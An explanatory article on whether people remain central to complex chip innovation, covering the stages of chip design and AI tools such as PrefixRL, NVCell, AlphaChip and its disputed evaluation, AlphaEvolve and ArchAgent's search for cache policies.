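# Human Researchers and AI Models in Complex Chip Innovation

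## How a chip is designed, and what counts as a complex innovation

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries a very large number of transistors, the microscopic switches that computers use to store and process data. Engineers design a chip by turning a purpose, such as ranking adverts at low cost, into geometric patterns that a factory can print. They do this in stages, and since the 1960s they have handed parts of the work to software. AI systems, the latest such software, arrange circuits on the silicon, write hardware code and find better versions of known processor parts. Many chip designers still expect people to remain central to the most complex innovations. Whether they are right depends on the decision, and the decisions are easiest to see by following one chip.

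### One accelerator, from purpose to product

MTIA 2i is an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, which Meta designed for its own data centres. *Meta’s Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes what Meta's engineers chose and what they had to repair or settle after the chips were made. A second useful example is Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator in service since 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) includes both the forecast behind the TPU and the model used to compare alternative designs.

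Chip design starts from a workload, the set of programs that the chip should run well. Meta's engineers picked inference (running a model that is already trained) for recommendation models, which choose the posts and adverts that users see. They wanted a chip that cost less to own and run than GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI, and that could still handle a wide range of models. People choose the workload, partly on the basis of forecasts. In 2013, Google forecast that it would have to double its data centres if users spoke to voice search for three minutes a day. Managers asked for ten times the performance of GPUs for the same money, and the team had its chip in service 15 months later.

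A mistake about the workload is the last to be found, because every later stage takes the workload as given. Meta's engineers designed MTIA 2i before ChatGPT set off the boom in large language models, and the chip is unsuitable for them. When running Llama2-7B, a small language model, it could not produce each token (a word or piece of a word) after the first within the required 60 milliseconds. Checking the design against its original requirements would not have caught this. The remedy was another generation of hardware. Meta later turned its MTIA 300 into the MTIA 400 to suit generative AI, with 51% more memory bandwidth.

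The next step is the specification, a document that states functions, performance targets and assumptions. Experienced engineers typically write it, according to *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026). A small ambiguity in the specification can pass through every later stage and appear months later as a wrong signal deep in the circuit, where the original misunderstanding is hard to recognize.

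Architecture covers the main decisions about what a chip computes, how its memory and processing units are organised, and how software can use it. MTIA 2i has a grid of 64 processing elements, joined by a network on the chip. Its most unusual feature is its memory. It has 256 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, backed by cheap low-power memory outside the chip, instead of the costly high-bandwidth memory used in AI GPUs. The on-chip memory delivers data 13 times faster than the outside memory, so the chip is quick while a model's working data fits inside and slows sharply when it doesn't. The architects were betting on how recommendation models reuse data, and the choice seems to have worked. Coburn and colleagues report that the chip reduced total cost of ownership by 44% on average compared with GPUs, though this is Meta's own figure, for models it had put into production.

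Other design choices in the same architecture were less successful. For example, the designers included circuits that can double throughput when a model's weights contain enough zeros in the right pattern. Meta hardly uses them because its recommendation models lose accuracy when engineers force the weights into that pattern. Nobody could be sure this would happen until engineers tried it on real models.

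### Searching a design space

Once an outline exists, someone has to decide how much memory the chip will have, how fast its clock will run and how large its multiplier array will be. The design space is the set of designs that a search may consider, and the evaluator is the simulator, proof tool or measurement that scores them.

Jouppi and colleagues wrote a performance model of the TPU whose predictions differed from the real chip by about 8% on average, then varied the main parameters between a quarter and four times their actual values. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled average performance, while quadrupling the clock speed did little on average. Enlarging the matrix unit, the block that multiplies grids of numbers, made performance slightly worse. For example, one of Google's models used a 600-by-600 matrix. A 256-by-256 unit covers it in nine steps, which take 18 microseconds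 in total. A 512-by-512 unit needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds, and much of the unit sits idle.

Software can run such a sweep without any insight into neural networks, but the results are only as good as the choice of what the evaluator measures. A model that counts clock cycles contains no information about what the developers who use the chip will want. The TPU's designers, for example, were surprised to find that the developers of Google's services insisted on fast individual answers. One team that had asked for a limit of 10 milliseconds in 2014 tightened it to 7 when it moved to the chip.

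### From code to silicon

The microarchitecture is the set of internal mechanisms that carry out the architecture. Each processing element in MTIA 2i contains two small general-purpose cores, a set of fixed units for jobs such as matrix multiplication, and a command processor that determines which job can run next. Engineers use simulators to help choose these mechanisms, and if a mechanism works but is slow, simulation or the first test programs usually reveal it. Meta's early programs showed that the cores could not issue instructions fast enough to keep the fixed units busy. The team added instructions that each do more work, including one that can sum as many as 128 rows of data, up from 32 in the older version.

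Engineers then write a register-transfer level (RTL) description of the circuit, usually in Verilog or SystemVerilog, which specifies what happens in each clock cycle. From this point on, they depend on electronic design automation (EDA) tools to simulate, check and lay out the circuit. A logic synthesis tool translates the RTL into logic gates, of which MTIA 2i has 2.35 billion. The tools flag syntax errors almost immediately, but valid code that describes the wrong behavior can go unnoticed for a long time.

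Verification checks, before manufacture, that a design does what its specification requires. Engineers write test programs that feed inputs to a simulated chip and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They also state properties that a proof tool tries to prove or disprove. Verification is the largest single task in many projects. *Design Conductor* (2026), a report on an AI agent that designs processors, puts it at over 50% of total spending, while *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 60% of the design cycle. Both figures are rules of thumb, and one measures money while the other measures time, so they neither confirm nor contradict each other.

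The next step is physical layout, in which placement software positions each gate and routing software draws the wires, within limits that engineers set. Layout involves trading off power, performance and area (PPA), since a faster circuit usually consumes more power or takes up more silicon. The tools can recheck timing and spacing after every change, so errors show early. This quick, numerical feedback also makes layout well suited to AI optimisation.

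Tape-out is the release of the finished design to the factory. People sign it off nervously, because a fault in the first chips made can force a respin, which means manufacturing the chip again. For the newest factory processes, the masks alone (the stencils for printing the circuit) cost an estimated $30 million or more, according to *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026).

The factory, in MTIA 2i's case TSMC with its 5-nanometre process, sends back chips that engineers test first in the laboratory and then in service. Three episodes at Meta show how much can remain open at this point:

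- The outside memory had no built-in error correction, and nobody had large-scale data on how often it failed. Of the first 1,700 servers that Meta sampled, 24% showed memory errors. The engineers turned on a correction scheme in the memory controller and accepted a loss of 10 to 15% in throughput.
- Tests on about 3,000 chips persuaded them to raise the clock from the planned 1.1 gigahertz to 1.35. Here the designers had been too cautious.
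- In 2024 a tougher stress test cut about 1% of the servers under test off from their accelerators. The cause was a circular wait. The chip's control core was waiting for data from the host computer, the data had to queue behind earlier transfers, and the on-chip network was holding up those transfers until the control core finished. Engineers broke the circle with a firmware update that moved the needed data into the chip's own memory.

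In all of these cases, people looked at evidence from real hardware and decided what to do, though Meta's automated testing platform caught the circular wait.

### The decisions that software already took over

The division of labour described above developed over time and could change again. In the early days engineers drew logic diagrams and placed gates by hand. The Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* traces logic simulators and place-and-route software to work at the chipmaker Fairchild in the 1960s, and commercial logic synthesis to the 1980s. In 1985, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Tangent Systems announced automatic layout products that began to spread through the industry. The industry needed them because chips by then contained too many elements for people to place by hand, as Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled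 With Complexity* recounts.

For a generation, chip engineers have left most individual placement decisions to programs. The engineers' own work has moved from specifying gates to writing code, and then to setting goals, and people don't generally regard the programs as leading chip innovation.

Zang and colleagues arrange this history on a scale that resembles the one for self-driving cars. At level 0 people do everything, at level 1 algorithms solve sub-problems such as synthesis and placement, and at level 2, roughly 2018 to 2023, machine learning predicts outcomes and tunes settings. At level 3, which they call the current frontier, agents (AI models that work through many steps on their own, using tools and reacting to the results) carry out tasks while people monitor them. At level 4 AI would run the whole flow from RTL to finished layout. The scale slightly oversimplifies the early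 period, since it dates purely manual layout to before the 1980s and Fairchild had layout software well before then. A bigger limitation is that even at level 4 "human defines intent" and the flow starts from existing RTL, so a chip industry could reach the top of the scale with people still choosing every workload and architecture.

It is therefore still unclear which decisions will move from people to AI models next, and whether those near the start of the design process will move at all.

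### Complex is one thing, novel another

Some innovations are better solutions within a fixed design space. Jouppi and colleagues used their performance model to sketch an improved TPU with the faster graphics memory available at the time. They estimated that it would run Google's mix of programs 3.9 times as fast, or 3.2 times when they included the time spent communicating with the host computer. Although the gain is large, the design combined known elements, and the existing model could evaluate it. AI-optimised layouts are also innovations of this kind.

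A harder kind of innovation puts a new mechanism inside a known component. Google's next TPU had to train models as well as run them, and *Google's Training Chips Revealed* (Norrie, Patil and colleagues, 2020) lists among the requirements a wider range of numbers than 8-bit integers can express. The designers used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps the range of the usual 32-bit format but has less precision. In his slides on the TPU, Jouppi counts bfloat16 among the chip's key features because it saved multiplier circuitry and let the same models train on CPUs, GPUs and TPUs. The multiplier was an old component, but it now worked on a different kind of number. An automated search might well have found bfloat16 if it were free to divide 16 bits in any way between range and precision, but not if it were restricted to the standard formats. This shows that the border between optimising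 and inventing depends on which options people include in the design space.

A new architecture or device technology changes the set of possible designs to search. The first TPU left out caches, branch prediction and most of the other machinery that general-purpose processors use to run varied programs quickly, and devoted a quarter of its area to one grid of 65,536 multipliers. On Google's own programs, it ran on average 15 to 30 times as fast as a contemporary CPU or GPU. The method of passing data through that grid dates back to at least 1980, but building a data-centre chip around it for neural networks was new. The FinFET, a transistor whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin, was a comparable step in device technology.

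TPUv3 is a borderline case. It has twice as many matrix units as TPUv2, twice the memory capacity, and a clock 1.3 times as fast, and Google linked up to 1,024 of these chips into one supercomputer. The engineering is complex by any ordinary standard, but Jouppi (2021) calls the chip a "mild redesign" of its predecessor. According to the slides, most of the team was still busy getting TPUv2 to work, so the engineers changed little of the logic and reworked the layout to fit more of it.

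A design's complexity depends on how many parts and decisions have to fit together, and its novelty depends on how much it differs from what existed before. A layout of a billion transistors can be complex without containing a new idea, while the bfloat16 number format is novel but simple enough to describe in a sentence. When designers say that people will stay central to complex innovation, they mean work that is both complex and novel. An AI system that lays out an enormous chip or finds a clever small circuit therefore has not shown that they are wrong.

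### Three claims under one name

"Central" also needs a definition. The claim worth testing is that people make the decisions that distinguish a new chip from its predecessors, while software helps carry them out. People can make this claim about today, the next several years, or all time. If "central" means only that some person wants a chip and pays for it, the claim is safe but not very interesting.

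The claim about today describes ordinary practice. Chips in real use would count against it if an AI system had conceived their architecture and records showed that the engineers had approved the main ideas rather than supplied them. Public examples are lacking. *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, a September 2026 overview from Tom's Hardware, found that engineers were still defining architectures, including that of OpenAI's Jalapeño, although AI did much of that chip's implementation. Zang and colleagues noted in 2025 that no agent built on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help. An agent could do so without disproving the claim if people had still written the specification.

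The claim about the coming years is a forecast, so it needs a date. Experts told Communications of the ACM's *AI Reinvents Chip Design* in 2024 that AI would not replace human designers for the foreseeable future, which is hard to disprove because it sets no date. If the date were, say, 2032, the telling evidence against the forecast would be that the human share (the fraction of the original working time that people must still supply) was falling from one project to the next, and that AI systems were taking over architecture and specification after code and layout. A fall in the human share of only code and layout would not contradict the forecast.

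The claim that AI can never lead complex chip innovation is by far the strongest, and defending it requires identifying some part of the work that no machine could ever do. One well-documented case of AI leading the design of a complex and novel chip, starting with the choice of workload, would remove most of the grounds for believing it. AI's present failures do little to support it, since there was also a time when no program could lay out a circuit.

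Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, leans towards people designing chips for now and machines doing so eventually. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, he says Nvidia is still "a long way" from chips designed without people. In Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, he describes a master agent that would direct others. *Design Conductor 2.0*, by contrast, already credits its agent with "architecture judgment".

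## Optimising a design that people have specified

Dally expects machines to design chips eventually, partly because of two programs that Nvidia already uses. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI pretty hard* reports that he described both at the company's GTC conference in March 2026. NVCell lays out standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates and latches, from which engineers build larger ones. Nvidia's library has about 2,500 to 3,000 of these cells, and moving it to a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. NVCell does this overnight on one GPU. PrefixRL designs circuits that add numbers. Dally called its designs "totally bizarre" but "20 or 30% better than the human designs".

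Both programs use reinforcement learning, in which software makes moves, receives a numerical reward and learns which moves lead to higher rewards. The method is best known for its success at Go and Atari games. It suits a circuit problem once people have set the problem up like a game, with a fixed goal, a set of legal moves, and a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times without human input.

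### A four-bit adder as a game

Carries make binary addition hard for a circuit, because the carry out of one position can depend on every position below it. Each position either generates a carry (both of its bits are 1), passes on a carry from below (exactly one bit is 1) or stops it (both are 0). A circuit can merge two neighbouring groups of positions into one. The merged group generates a carry if its upper part does, or if its lower part does and the upper part passes it on. Engineers write this merge as ∘ and can group a series of merges in any way without changing the result, just as (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c).

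Call the four positions x0 to x3, starting from the right. The circuit needs three results: y1, which merges positions 1 and 0, y2, which merges positions 2 to 0, and y3, which merges all four. Here are two ways to get them:

- **A chain.** y1 = x1 ∘ x0, then y2 = x2 ∘ y1, then y3 = x3 ∘ y2. This needs three merging nodes, and each has to wait for the one before.
- **A shortcut.** The circuit computes an extra result, z = x3 ∘ x2, at the same time as y1. Then it computes y2 as before and y3 = z ∘ y1 in parallel. This needs four nodes but only two steps.

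*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) treats the diagram of nodes as the state of the game. Each move adds or removes a node. If a new node needs an input that doesn't exist yet, the software adds that too. For example, if the agent adds a node to the chain for positions 3 to 1, the software also adds the node for positions 2 to 1. The agent can therefore build a slow or bulky adder, but not one that adds incorrectly.

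The reward has two parts, the area saved and the delay saved. As a rough illustration, count each node as 1 unit of area and each step as 1 unit of delay. Going from the chain to the shortcut raises the area from 3 to 4 and cuts the delay from 3 to 2, so the reward is −1 for area and +1 for delay. Whether this is a good move depends on weights that people choose. If delay counts for 70% and area for 30%, the move scores 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If the weights are reversed, it scores −0.4 and the agent should keep the chain. Roy and colleagues trained agents with 15 different weightings to get a range of adders from small to fast.

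A person could easily check every four-bit adder of this kind, since there are only three optional places for a node. A 32-bit adder has 465 such places, which allows up to 2^465 diagrams. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 places. The agent's neural network estimates how much each possible move will reduce area and delay, including the reductions from later moves.

The real scores come from a synthesis tool, which resizes the gates before measuring the circuit. This takes about 36 seconds for a 64-bit adder. NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports over 32,000 GPU hours of training for the 64-bit case, with 256 CPUs running the physical simulation for each GPU.

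Roy and colleagues also trained agents on a quick formula instead of the slow score. The formula gives every node the same area and a delay that grows with the number of nodes it feeds. By that formula, the agents' 32-bit adders beat the best earlier designs from a rival search method, with 11.7% less area at the fastest setting. After synthesis, however, adders built to a pattern that Jack Sklansky published in 1960 could be both faster and smaller than the agents', so the formula was a poor guide to real circuits.

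### What Nvidia's percentages compare

Roy and colleagues report that designing with synthesis in the loop produced 32-bit adders with up to 16.0% less area than earlier designs at the same delay, though the saving was only 2 to 8% over much of the range of delays. For 64-bit adders, the saving reached 30.2% and was typically 12 to 20% in the middle of the range. The earlier designs included Sklansky's pattern and two other classic human designs, as well as adders found by other search programs. The company separately reports a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool.

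Dally's "20 or 30%" therefore fits the larger adders at their best settings, and some of the competing designs came from other software. When the team rebuilt seven of the adders with a commercial tool and an 8-nanometre cell library, which the agents had never seen, the rebuilt adders still beat the tool's own at all but the tightest delay target. Nvidia says its Hopper GPUs contain nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits.

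For NVCell, the published baseline is a library that layout engineers drew by hand. The main aim is to make each cell as narrow as possible, because the height is the same for the whole library. Ren, Fojtik and Khailany (2021), in *NVCell*, combine several methods, only some of which learn:

1. A simulated annealing program arranges the transistors. It makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement, to avoid getting stuck. A learned model predicts whether the wires will fit.
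2. A genetic algorithm breeds candidate wirings by combining parts of earlier ones.
3. A reinforcement learning agent adds bits of metal to fix violations of the factory's design rules, such as wires that are too close together. It pays a small penalty for each step and earns a large reward for removing violations.

The team trained the rule-fixing agent on a single flip-flop, a cell that stores one bit, and it then worked on all the other cells they tried. This makes sense because rule violations are local and the same awkward wire patterns turn up in many cells.

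NVCell produced clean layouts for over 92% of more than 1,000 single-row cells. Of these layouts, 15% were narrower than the engineers' versions, under 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. So "better than human" in 2021 meant equal in most cases and better in some. The engineers hadn't tried to minimise the width of every cell, and the program couldn't yet handle cells that span several rows. Dally's 2026 statement was about later versions, and he also claimed gains in power and delay, which the 2021 paper doesn't compare.

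The time saved is still impressive. Eighty person-months for up to 3,000 cells comes to a little over half a working day per cell, so the work was skilled but repetitive, and a rule checker was used to determine when each cell was finished. The comparison leaves out the effort of building NVCell, though Nvidia can spread that effort over every new process.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip works on a larger scale, placing macros (large ready-made components such as memories) among the much smaller standard cells. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and reported that an agent trained on earlier chip blocks produces better placements for new ones, and produces them faster.

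The software first divides the chip area into a grid and groups the standard cells into clusters. The agent then places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid square. After the last macro, another program positions the clusters by treating the connections as springs. The agent gets a score only after this step. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises the method for low sample efficiency, meaning that it needs a great many attempts to learn.

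The score is a proxy cost, a quick substitute for the qualities that engineers care about. It adds the estimated wire length to half the density and half the congestion (how crowded the wiring will be), and lower is better. In Google's public example, a small processor called Ariane with 133 macros, the best reference layout had a wire length of 0.098, a density of 0.511 and a congestion of 0.868, which gives a cost of about 0.79. A commercial tool then places the individual standard cells and draws the wires.

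*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google has used AlphaChip for 10 layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in TPU v5p, 25 in Trillium (the next TPU) and 7 in the Axion data-centre CPU. It also reports that AlphaChip beat human experts by a wider margin in each TPU generation, but these are Google's own comparisons, on blocks that outsiders can't inspect. Even after AlphaChip's layouts measured better, its developers had to work for a long time before the TPU team trusted the layouts.

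### The dispute over AlphaChip

In June 2021, Google's researchers published the method in *Nature* and claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. Another group at Google argued in a 2022 study that properly tuned simulated annealing did better. Google declined to publish the study, and Goldie and colleagues say an independent committee inside the company found that the data didn't support the study's claims. Google released code for its method the same year, but it provided parts only as a compiled program that outsiders couldn't read.

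Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the undisclosed parts of the method and tested it on public designs, where annealing and human experts did better (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*). A few months later, Markov (2023) combined these results with those of the internal Google group in *The False Dawn*. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper in September 2023 and began an investigation.

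*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) is the fullest version of the criticism. Igor Markov, a specialist in placement software, objects that the *Nature* paper reported on only five of Google's own blocks and disclosed neither the blocks nor the skill and effort of the human designers it claimed to beat. The six-hour figure also left out pre-training time on earlier blocks. Markov also cites fraud allegations from a former employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct, and *Nature* removed its warning in September 2024 and published their addendum.

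In Google's reply of November 2024, Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego group hadn't tested Google's method at all, because its version had no pre-training. On Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one reached in 6. They add that the group used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on old manufacturing technologies. They also report a blind comparison from May 2020 in which AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, not counting ties. The vendors' licences forbid publishing such comparisons in detail.

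Some of these objections were fair, and the critics have since dealt with most of them. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, revised 2025) started from the pre-trained model Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended training, used about ten times as many collectors as before and added 7-nanometre designs. On Google's Ariane example, their AlphaChip runs got a better proxy cost than Google's published reference, so it's hard to argue that they ran it wrongly.

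Across nine test cases, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven and a better proxy cost in six, though AlphaChip had the smaller total timing shortfall in six. (The timing shortfall is the amount by which signals miss their deadlines, added up over the chip.) On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. The results for one of these, the four-core BlackParrot processor in a 45-nanometre process, show how far apart the methods can be:

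| Method | Wire length (metres) | Total timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 322 | not applicable (under 12 hours' work) |

Pre-training mattered less than Google suggested in some cases and more in others. On the ordinary Ariane designs, agents with and without it took about the same time to reach a good layout. On a version with 532 macros, training from scratch failed while the pre-trained model succeeded. Annealing found a better layout than the pre-trained model, however, and used far less computing.

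The scoring formula may explain much of this. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts with good proxy costs and checked whether their ranking by proxy cost matched their ranking after routing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length but only 0.09 for the total timing shortfall. Like the adder agents trained on a formula, AlphaChip was optimising a score that only partly matched what its users wanted.

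Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own invention, and point out that Markov co-wrote the internal Google study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Kahng is the senior author of one of the programs that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. But the San Diego group published its test cases and scripts, so anyone with the right licences can repeat the work. Google hasn't released the TPU blocks, and didn't supply benchmarks when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the original claims. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they are fit for real chips, but it doesn't show outsiders whether an algorithm needing less computation would have done as well.

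Which algorithm wins hardly matters to the question of how central people are. A defeat for AlphaChip would be a poor argument that layout needs people, because the commercial placer is also software, and it produced shorter wires than the human experts in all nine of Cheng and colleagues' cases. The experts still had the smaller timing shortfall in seven of those cases, so people aren't obsolete even here. Markov doesn't argue from AlphaChip's performance that layout needs people. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports him as saying that placement algorithms now routinely outperform human designers.

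### Settings, code and metal shapes

Synopsys sells a more modest optimiser, DSO.ai, which searches for good settings in the existing design flow. The flow has too many switches and targets for an engineer to try every combination. According to Tom's Hardware, DSO.ai has passed 100 production tape-outs, and Synopsys reports more than triple the productivity and up to 25% less power for customers such as STMicroelectronics and SK hynix. Those gains are the vendor's own figures, and the 25% is a best case. The tape-outs do at least show that chip companies are willing to use the tool for real products.

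Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve changes the code itself. It uses a language model to propose edits to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit, removing bits that the calculation didn't need. The TPU's designers checked the change and accepted it for an upcoming chip. According to the accompanying technical report, the synthesis tools would have caught the same waste later, so the practical gain was probably small. However, specialists had already optimised the circuit heavily, and the change was in Verilog, which they could read and check.

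The radio-frequency circuits from Princeton University are much harder to understand. Researchers there and at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to generate wireless circuits that *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes as high-performing and contrary to the usual rules of thumb. Their designs include power amplifiers for 30 to 120 gigahertz, frequencies at which the shape of the metal largely determines how it affects a signal. Engineers normally combine a few familiar shapes whose behaviour they can calculate. The Princeton program instead treats the metal as a grid of pixels that it can fill in any pattern, and a neural network predicts each pattern's behaviour much faster than a full electromagnetic simulation.

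The resulting patterns look almost random. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton work, has said that people can't really understand them, and that human designers still have to correct some of the program's mistakes. It's unclear how an engineer should correct a pattern that people can't really understand, other than by running the search again.

### Do designs that no human would draw count as innovation?

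The strangeness of a design is weak evidence either way. A design may look strange only because people prefer tidy patterns, which are easier to draw, explain and check. Tom's Hardware quotes Borivoje Nikolić, a chip researcher at Berkeley, as saying that engineers who move a design to a new process tend to assume the old arrangement is still close to the best one, and that AI may not be held back by that assumption.

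A better test is whether people would call the design an innovation if a person had found it. Two of the human baselines for PrefixRL are the Kogge-Stone adder of 1973 and the Brent-Kung adder of 1982, each named after the people who found it. Both are among the diagrams that PrefixRL searches. If they were innovations, it seems unfair to refuse to call a better diagram from the same space an innovation just because a program found it.

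The one real difference is that Kogge and Stone supplied a rule that gives an adder of any width and explained why it is fast, while PrefixRL supplies one irregular adder for one width. An engineer who wants a 128-bit version can't extend the pattern and would have to train the model again, and the computation this takes rises steeply with width. So PrefixRL produced an innovative adder without adding much to what engineers know, which may be enough for a company that sells GPUs.

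By the standard that matters for the designers' claim, though, none of these systems led the innovation. People had made the decisions that defined each problem:

| System | What people supplied | What the software found |
|---|---|---|
| PrefixRL | The function of the circuit, the possible nodes, the repair rule, the weights for area and delay, the synthesis tool | Which nodes to include |
| NVCell | The transistors of each cell and their connections, the cell height, the design rules, the rule checker | Positions and wiring |
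| AlphaChip | The blocks and their connections, the chip outline, the cost formula, the practice blocks | Positions of the macros |
| DSO.ai | The RTL, the design flow, the targets for power, performance and area | Settings for the tools |
| AlphaEvolve | A working circuit, the aim of saving area and power, the tests, the final review | Bits to remove |
| Princeton's program | The required signal behaviour, the available metal area, simulated examples, corrections | The metal shapes |

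The human column is long, but it includes very different kinds of work. An expert has to think about how to write the rules for a legal adder, but the same rules then apply to every later adder. Choosing the score is harder, as the adder formula and AlphaChip's proxy cost both showed. Markov told Tom's Hardware that asking for the best AI chip without defining "best" exactly leads to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which people keep having to rule out answers they didn't want. Some researchers now want software to learn the score as well. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* argues for inferring it from expert layouts, since a good placement depends on wiring, power delivery and electrical effects that a simple formula leaves out. People would then supply examples instead of an explicit rule.

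Less of the design is now fixed in advance for standard cells, too. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (2024) describes a language model that groups transistors to guide the layout and debugs cells that the software can't wire. It reports up to 19.4% less area on selected complex cells in a 2-nanometre process, but the model's instructions included the designers' expertise. *TOPCELL* (2026) lets a language model change the cell's topology, or how its transistors connect, which NVCell had to treat as fixed.

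## Discovering new processor mechanisms by automated search

TOPCELL can rearrange a cell, but the cell still has to compute the function that people gave it. A search has more freedom in microarchitecture, where many mechanisms, such as cache replacement, rely on guesses about what a program will do next. A bad guess slows the program down but doesn't make the answer wrong, so a designer can try almost any rule that fits on the chip.

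### Which data should a full cache throw out?

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from the larger, slower main memory. If the cache holds the data a program needs, the access is a hit and the processor continues. If not, it is a miss, and a miss in the last cache before main memory delays the processor by hundreds of clock cycles. When the cache is full, each new item must replace an old one, and the replacement policy determines which.

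Suppose a cache has room for two items and a program asks for A, B, C, A, D, E and A. The classic policy, least recently used (LRU), throws out the item that the program has left alone for longest. Here it is next to a policy that hangs on to A:

| Request | LRU | LRU's cache afterwards | Policy that keeps A | Its cache afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | miss | A | miss | A |
| B | miss | A, B | miss | A, B |
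| C | miss | B, C | miss | A, C |
| A | miss | C, A | hit | A, C |
| D | miss | A, D | miss | A, D |
| E | miss | D, E | miss | A, E |
| A | miss | E, A | hit | A, E |

LRU misses every time. The other policy gets two hits, which is the maximum, because each of the five items has to miss once.

A real policy has no access to future requests, but it can track which instruction requested each item. If one instruction loads A repeatedly while another loads B, C, D and E only once each, the policy can learn to discard the second instruction's data first. Mockingjay, a policy from 2022, uses the instruction's address to predict how long it will be until the program needs an item again, and discards the item with the longest predicted wait.

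### The ArchAgent loop

ArchAgent, built by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, tries to improve on policies like Mockingjay. It connects AlphaEvolve, the program that trimmed a TPU circuit, to ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. A language model receives a prompt together with the code and scores of earlier policies. The prompt tells it to act as an expert computer architect, to win a cache replacement championship, and to use no more than 48 kilobytes for the policy's own records.
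2. The model edits the policy's C++ code. It can add, change or delete any of the logic.
3. ChampSim runs the new policy on traces, which are recordings of the instructions and memory addresses of real programs. It measures instructions per cycle (IPC), the average number of instructions that the simulated processor completes in each clock cycle.
4. The code and its score go into a database. Policies that score well, along with some that are unlike the others, become the raw material for the next round.

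The simulator is the slow part of the search. A full test runs a billion instructions for each program and can take over 12 hours, so for the single-core search the team used at most 100 million instructions and kept each test under an hour. They reran the final candidates at full length. The language models were two versions of Gemini 2.5, from 2025, so a current model might do better.

### A small gain on old ground and a larger one on new ground

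SPEC 2006 is a set of benchmark programs that cache designers have worked on for many years. On 19 of its memory-intensive programs, with a single core and with prefetching (fetching data before the program needs it), Mockingjay is 7.0% faster than LRU. After 18 days, ArchAgent had produced Policy31, which was 8.0% faster than LRU and 0.9% faster than Mockingjay. That gain is comparable to the 1.2% by which Mockingjay beat its predecessor in this kind of test. The best human policies already reach about 90% of the best possible hit rate, so there isn't much left to gain.

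The second target was a set of 11 traces from Google's data centres, run on four simulated cores. In two days ArchAgent produced Policy62, which was 8.2% faster than LRU. The best earlier policy on these traces, SHiP, was 2.9% faster than LRU, and the difference between the two is the 5.3% that Gupta and colleagues report. Mockingjay was 9.5% *slower* than LRU on these traces because its designers had tuned it for programs like those in SPEC, which behave differently from data-centre programs. So the larger gain came in a shorter time partly because human designers had hardly explored policies for data-centre programs.

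The final tests for both results used the same programs as the search but ran them for longer. The results therefore show that the policies suit those programs, but not that they would speed up others. This limitation may matter less to a company that runs the same few programs on a vast number of servers.

Gupta and colleagues also estimate that ArchAgent made its gains three to five times faster than people had. They asked the designers of earlier policies how long the work had taken and compared the answers with ArchAgent's search time, which doesn't include the time spent building ArchAgent or checking its results.

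### What was new in the winning logic

Policy31 keeps Mockingjay's predictions and adds four mechanisms. The team switched these on one at a time and found that two supplied most of the gain. One, called Hawks and Doves, gives each item a counter that starts at 0, rises with every hit and stops at 3. The policy shortens the item's predicted wait by a bonus for each counted hit. Suppose item X has a predicted wait of 10 and no hits, while item Y has a predicted wait of 12 and three hits. Mockingjay would throw out Y. With a bonus of 2 per hit, Y's predicted wait drops to 6, so Policy31 throws out X. The other useful mechanism tracks the overall miss rate and admits new items more cautiously when it is high.

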